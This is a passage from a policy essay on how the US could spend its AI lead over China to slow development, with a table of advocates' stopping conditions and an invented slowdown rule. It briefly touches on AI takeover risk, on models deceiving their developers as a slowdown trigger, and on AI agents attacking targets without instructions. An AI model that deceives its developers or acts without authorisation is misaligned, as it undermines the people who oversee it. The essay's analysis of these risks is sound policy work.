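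| Lead and rule | Months of lead to spend | Full stop, rival at normal speed | Half speed, rival at normal speed | Half speed, rival at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months, keep 2 | 6 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 6 months, spend a quarter | 1.5 | 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 9 months, spend a quarter | 2.25 | 2.25 months | 4.5 months | 9 months |

The durations in the table are longer than the time that developers gain. A company that works at half speed for twelve months makes six months of progress, so it reaches dangerous capabilities six months later than it otherwise would. A complete stop of six months gains the same amount of time. Let d be the share of the rival's progress that depends on the leader's, so that the rival slows by d months for every month the leader gives up. The time gained is then

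(L − R) / (1 − d)

whether the leader stops or only slows. The three-quarters speed in the example corresponds to d = 0.5, and the time gained is twelve months. This is the shortest extra time that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. If the leader spends only a quarter of its lead, d would have to be more than 0.8 to gain a year, which means that more than four-fifths of Chinese progress would have to depend on American progress.

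Limiting how companies use computing power could make a partial slowdown much less of a sacrifice. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to put a more lasting policy in place.

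In one example, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on capability research from 64 percent to 15 percent. If research speed grows with roughly the square root of computing power, this reduces the company's research speed to a little under half. Suppose American companies make this cut and China's pace stays the same. If American and Chinese companies would otherwise advance equally fast, the American lead shrinks by slightly more than six months in a year, enough to use up a six-month lead. If American companies would otherwise be 1.9 times as fast, it shrinks by about one month.

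In the second case, even a six-month lead seems large enough for the cap, but that case assumes a speed advantage that implies the lead should have been growing by eleven months a year, and it has not. A government that adopted the cap could check the assumption by measuring the gap every month or two, and loosen the cap if China were catching up faster than expected. A complete stop would be riskier, because extra chips don't preserve a lead while the companies that own them have stopped using them for capability research.

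## Whether the argument can be tested: the critics' charge, the replies and the cases compared

Nobody can calculate how long a slowdown could last without deciding how much lead to keep in reserve and what should start it. Critics complain that people who want an American lead for the sake of safety rarely specify either, and that as a result nobody can show that the time to slow down has come.

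### How the argument can fit every observation

An official might support a lead because it gives time for safety work, but never say how large it must be, what danger would start a slowdown or who would order one. When the United States is two months ahead, the official thinks the race is too close to slow down. When it is two years ahead, the official thinks slowing down would waste a hard-won advantage. If a model behaves well, the official sees no reason for delay, and if it misbehaves, the official takes that as evidence of how bad it would be if China built it first. The official may sincerely believe all of this, but the advice is never to slow down, whatever happens, so no event could show that it was wrong.

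The pseudonymous essayist Gwern comes closest to making this whole charge, though no single critic makes all of it. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* asks supporters of a race to state their exit plan. Suppose the United States builds AGI a year before China. It could sabotage Chinese projects, seek a United Nations ban and enforce it with air strikes, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China catches up. Gwern wants supporters to say which of these they expect, who would do it, and why governments would not choose something easier. Until they do, Gwern considers their public proposals "not even wrong", a physicists' insult for claims too vague to test. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would spend the year on alignment, an option Gwern does not list. But that answer is incomplete, because China would still be close behind after that year.

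Gwern compares the race to the Manhattan Project, which began as an effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany did and continued after it became clear that Germany had no serious rival project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 for that reason, but hardly anyone followed him.

Bauschard focuses on the lack of a measure for the lead. He argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one country can do to the other, for example if China could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor counter. He asks whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, would survive the other side's countermeasures, and would last beyond the next model release. But he agrees that the United States must keep up with China, and he does not claim that the argument can never lead to caution. He also reports a limit from Amodei's September essay, that democracies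 can slow down only by the amount of their lead. This limit can be checked, since a nine-month delay with a six-month lead would exceed it. But it only caps how much a government can slow down and never requires it to do so.

Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that no evidence would be enough. He thinks AI companies define empirical evidence so narrowly that they can always carry on and see what happens, because the future will always be uncertain. Karpf raises the question of who decides, and objects to letting the industry set its own speed.

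In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding calls Anthropic dogmatic, meaning that it ignores evidence against its picture of the competition with China. He says the decisive date keeps moving. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, in May 2026 Anthropic wrote about 2028, and Ding expects the next paper to warn about 2030. The argument would be untestable if the deadline always stayed two years away. But one shift of a year or so is weak evidence that it will, especially as Amodei had told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that the critical period could come as late as 2030. Ding also doubts that a large American lead would make AI safer. He quotes Armstrong and colleagues in support, but the passage is about the number of teams in a race, not the size of the lead. He does not discuss stopping conditions.

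### Critics who think no condition would help

Two critiques from 2024 object instead that racing would fail even if its supporters stated exactly when they would slow down. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark attacks the "entente" strategy, Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies to get ahead in powerful AI. Tegmark calls it a suicide race because he expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so both sides would lose, whoever finished first. He challenges those who disagree to publish an actual plan for controlling such a system, which would count against his own view. His objection is that the strategy's supporters are wrong, not that their argument can't be tested.

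Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two beliefs held by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, China would have a strong reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished. It might hold back if it did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the Americans had got, or thought it could still win. Katzke and Futerman consider the first two implausible. The third implies a very close race, in which they think the "safety-buffer" would be "completely absent".

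If they are right, a lead long enough to allow time for safety work is also long enough to provoke an attack, and no lead of any size would work. This is a claim about how China would behave, so events could prove it wrong. The American lead of several months had not provoked an attack by December 2026, but that is weak evidence, because neither country had come close enough to superintelligence for the other to feel it was running out of time.

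### The cases compared

The charge fits some officials well. According to the Lawfare article, Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Which risk is greater should depend on how far ahead the United States is and how badly its systems behave, but Hegseth mentioned neither.

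Other people do see a large lead as a reason for caution. Abu Baker argued for a one-month slowdown because he thought China was further behind than many had expected.

The newest position in the comparison is Lifland's (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowing, far longer than the American lead would allow. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

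| Position | Measure of the lead | Size | Amount to spend | What starts the slowdown | What ends it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Closeness to AGI | Not stated | OpenAI's whole position | A suitable rival close to AGI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Officials who want the largest lead or dominance, 2022–2026 | Chips, or not stated | No upper limit | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |
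| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Calendar time | About two years | Three or six months in his examples | Doubt that alignment methods will still work | "Extremely high confidence" that they will | The US government |
| Amodei, early 2025 | Calendar time | One to two years | Perhaps six months | Powerful AI approaching, with compelling evidence of danger | Firmer interpretability | Not stated |
| Anthropic's policy paper, May 2026 | Months until China catches up | 12 to 24 months | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody |
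| Anthropic's safety policy, July 2026 | Whether a competitor will soon match it | "Significant" | Whatever exceeds that | A highly capable model without a strong safety argument | A strong argument, or a lost lead | Anthropic |
| Marsh's Plan B | US lead in capabilities | At least one year | The lead | The most capable AI that people can control | Not stated | The US government |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown branch | Months | Two months | Most of it | Signs that a model is deceiving its developers | Systems that researchers can trust | Company leaders and officials |
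| Alexander's fallback, 2026 | Distance to the nearest careless company | No minimum | Almost all of it | Very powerful AI | A careless rival about to overtake | The companies |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | None | "Enough", with no number | 60 to 90 days per model, or longer | A much stronger model, or weak safeguards | The end of the wait, or adequate safeguards | A government agency |
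| Anthropic's own measures, November 2026 | None | Not stated | 14 days per model and at least six weeks | A new model, or weak safeguards | The end of the wait, or Anthropic's satisfaction | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, November 2026 | None | No lead required | Not stated | Reaching an agreed capability | Proof of adequate safeguards | The companies |
| Lifland, December 2026 | US lead over China | None required | As much as possible without losing | Nothing further; he would start now | Failed talks with a China set on racing | Not stated |

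Critics charge that advocates name nothing that would make them slow down. Taken literally, this is true of only two of the thirteen rows: the officials who want the largest possible lead or dominance, and Anthropic's May paper. The other eleven name something, but not in a form that an outsider could check. Nobody gives a reserve in months, and the only resumption condition with a definite test is the end of a waiting period.

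Only five rows put a number on the lead, and the smallest number comes from a work of fiction. The proposals of November 2026 give no minimum lead, but they describe in more detail which models and safeguards would cause a delay. Aschenbrenner in 2024 and Amodei in 2025 did roughly the opposite, giving figures for the lead but less detail on what would trigger a delay. Combining the older figures with the newer triggers would give most of a stopping condition.

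Lifland's rule is clear about when to start, but he gives no date or event that would show the talks had failed. A government that wanted to race could therefore abandon the talks after a week, and one that wanted to keep pausing could negotiate for years.

### Whether advocates must wait for the evidence

Amodei has a reply in the September essay, where he dismisses the 2023 calls for a pause because people could have learned too little from that year's models. If slowing down is useful only once there is something to learn, nobody could have named the right moment in advance.

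That is a good reason for not giving a date, but Amodei could still have described the evidence that would justify slowing down. In the same essay, he says the 2023 models could not act coherently as agents in the world or carry out significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. If he had published that list of abilities in 2023 as the conditions for slowing down, outsiders could have checked every new model against it. Doctors running a clinical trial don't know whether the drug works either, but they can agree beforehand how many deaths would make them stop.

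An example from Katzke and Futerman shows what such a commitment could look like. A government believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. By the same reasoning, it should stop if its estimate of the risk of losing control rises above 20 percent, as it might after a serious incident. The percentages are invented, and nobody can measure such risks precisely. But an advocate who published a pair of estimates would have to explain after each incident why the estimates had or had not changed.

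Two people could accept the same estimates and still disagree about whether to slow down. A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that the real dispute is whether losing control of AI is more likely, or worse, than permanent authoritarian rule. An advocate who thinks authoritarian rule would be as bad as losing control can openly ask for stronger evidence of danger before slowing down.

Amodei's wariness of fixed rules is a stronger objection to exact thresholds, because early thresholds will often be wrong. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. But an author can revise a public condition and explain why, and readers can then check whether every revision postpones the slowdown.

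### What a rival could do with a published threshold

A government might also refuse to publish its condition for slowing down because China would exploit it, though none of the advocates appears to have made this reply in public. If Washington announced that it would slow down once it was a year ahead, Chinese companies would have a reason to look a year behind. They could keep their best models private until the Americans slowed, then use the time to catch up.

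Keeping the condition secret would not help much, because a slowdown is hard to hide. A reserve offers better protection. If American companies speed up again when the lead falls to four months, a rival can gain only the months above four, plus any progress it conceals. The government should therefore make the reserve large enough to allow for hidden progress.

Publication can also make a rival more willing to hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's simple model of the race, two states each receive 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone receives 2, and the one that held back receives 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, it expects 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever

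p > 1/9

so each state needs only modest confidence in the other. A public promise to hold back if the other side does too could supply it. The result depends on the payoffs, however. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each state would need to think the other more likely than not to hold back. Katzke and Futerman keep the payoff for racing alone low because they think even the winner would risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy.

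Stan reports that Beijing objected to Amodei's September plan. The objection shows how an offer can fail when it comes with tighter chip controls. A stopping condition paired with a promise about chips might have a better chance, but it would also reduce the pressure that keeps the lead large.

### Whether the slowing of 2026 answers the critics

The most direct reply to the charge is that some advocates did slow down. Amodei makes a version of this reply in the November essay, writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but adds that at other times it does not, and that sometimes it has no real choice.

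Anthropic's delay refutes the claim that people who make this argument never act cautiously, but it is less clear that the argument produced the caution. The lead was still shorter than Amodei had wanted, so anyone who treated his 2025 figures as a rule would have expected him to keep going.

His April 2025 footnote about compelling evidence of danger did better, since he called for a slowdown within two months of learning about the Hugging Face break-in. That counts in favour of the argument, because he had said beforehand what kind of event could change his mind. But he had not said how serious the event had to be, so in June 2026 nobody could have used the footnote to work out whether a given incident would be enough. The footnote would have fitted equally well if he had dismissed the break-in as one company's mistake.

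Amodei could explain the change by saying that a country needs a smaller lead as the danger grows. That view is sensible and would account for a call to slow down with a lead of six to twelve months. But it would also be a new rule, and he has not said how much danger justifies slowing down at a given lead. A critic therefore cannot tell whether a three-month lead would still be enough after a worse incident, or whether Anthropic would again call the race too close.

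So the events of 2026 showed that advocates of a lead can slow down before they get the lead they asked for, which counts against the critics. But nobody could have learned from the advocates' published conditions when they would slow down, and this supports the critics.

### A stopping condition that would meet the charge

The following rule is invented. It answers all six questions and is meant for a lead of roughly the present size:

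> A federal agency measures the lead whenever a Chinese company releases a stronger model, by counting the months since an American model first did equally well on a secret set of tasks. A slowdown starts if the lead is above four months and the agency has found, within the past year, either that AI agents attacked outside targets without instructions or that AI has doubled the pace of AI research. The head of the agency must order the slowdown within 14 days of the finding, and only the president can overrule the order, publicly and in writing. Each frontier company then cuts the computing power it uses for capability research to a quarter of its previous level. If the lead falls to four months, which is the reserve, companies may speed up, but only enough to stop it shrinking further. A company may return to full speed once its methods find at least 18 of 20 flaws that outside examiners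 have hidden in copies of its best model.

Under the square-root rule based on Parrack's estimate, a quarter of the chips would allow about half the speed. The reserve equals the four months China gains in *AI 2027*, mostly by stealing a model. The paragraph on speeding up follows Lifland's last resort of going as slowly as possible without losing, so no company has to choose between a complete stop and full speed.

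The rule gives different answers at different times, which the critics say the argument cannot do. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, test scores suggested a lead of about four months. The danger condition would have been met, but there would have been no lead to spare, so the rule would not have required a slowdown. By 23 October, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lead was six months and the July finding was still less than a year old, so companies would have had to slow down within two weeks.

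They could have given up two months of their lead. If Chinese and American research normally moved at the same speed and China didn't slow down, American companies could have worked at half speed for four months, gaining two months for safety work. They would then have had to return to full speed to keep the reserve. If half of China's progress depended on American progress, they could have worked at half speed for eight months and gained four. And if Parrack is right that American companies can do research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese companies, they could have worked at half speed for more than three years before using up the two months.

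The test for resuming is demanding enough to stop a company with mediocre methods. A company that can find 70 percent of hidden flaws has about a 4 percent chance of finding at least 18 of 20, while one that can find 95 percent has about a 92 percent chance. Examiners would need to hide new flaws for each attempt and limit the number of attempts, since a company that kept trying would eventually pass by chance.

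### What the rule would cost

On the least favourable assumptions, this rule would require the United States to give up a third of a six-month lead to gain two months of extra time. That is a much larger effect than the 1 or 2 percent by which, in Astral Codex Ten's estimate, the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would perhaps affect the race with China. The shortest extra time that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk is a year.

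It would also have done nothing in July, just after the incident that alarmed so many people. Any rule that protects a reserve has this weakness, because it allows full speed whenever the race is close, even if the systems are behaving badly. A government that wanted protection when the race is close would need rules that apply regardless of the lead, such as Amodei's waiting periods, or an agreement with China.

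Companies would have a reason to hide incidents that might start a slowdown. Evaluators inside the companies could make that harder, but they could not inspect Chinese companies, which might keep strong models private to make the American lead look longer than it was.

The examination is far weaker than the standard Tegmark wants, which is quantitative guarantees for AGI like those for jet engines, whose failure rate he puts below 0.0001 percent an hour. Engineers would need about three million hours without a failure to show such a rate with 95 percent confidence from testing alone. A test with twenty hidden flaws cannot provide evidence close to that. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own during training, so a company could pass the examination and still build a system that nobody can control.

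On Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, a lead as small as the four-month reserve might make an attack less likely, because China would believe it could still win. But the reserve would leave very little time to deal with a problem that appeared late, when AI was improving fastest. A president might also decide that two months of safety work were not worth a third of the lead, and overrule the order.
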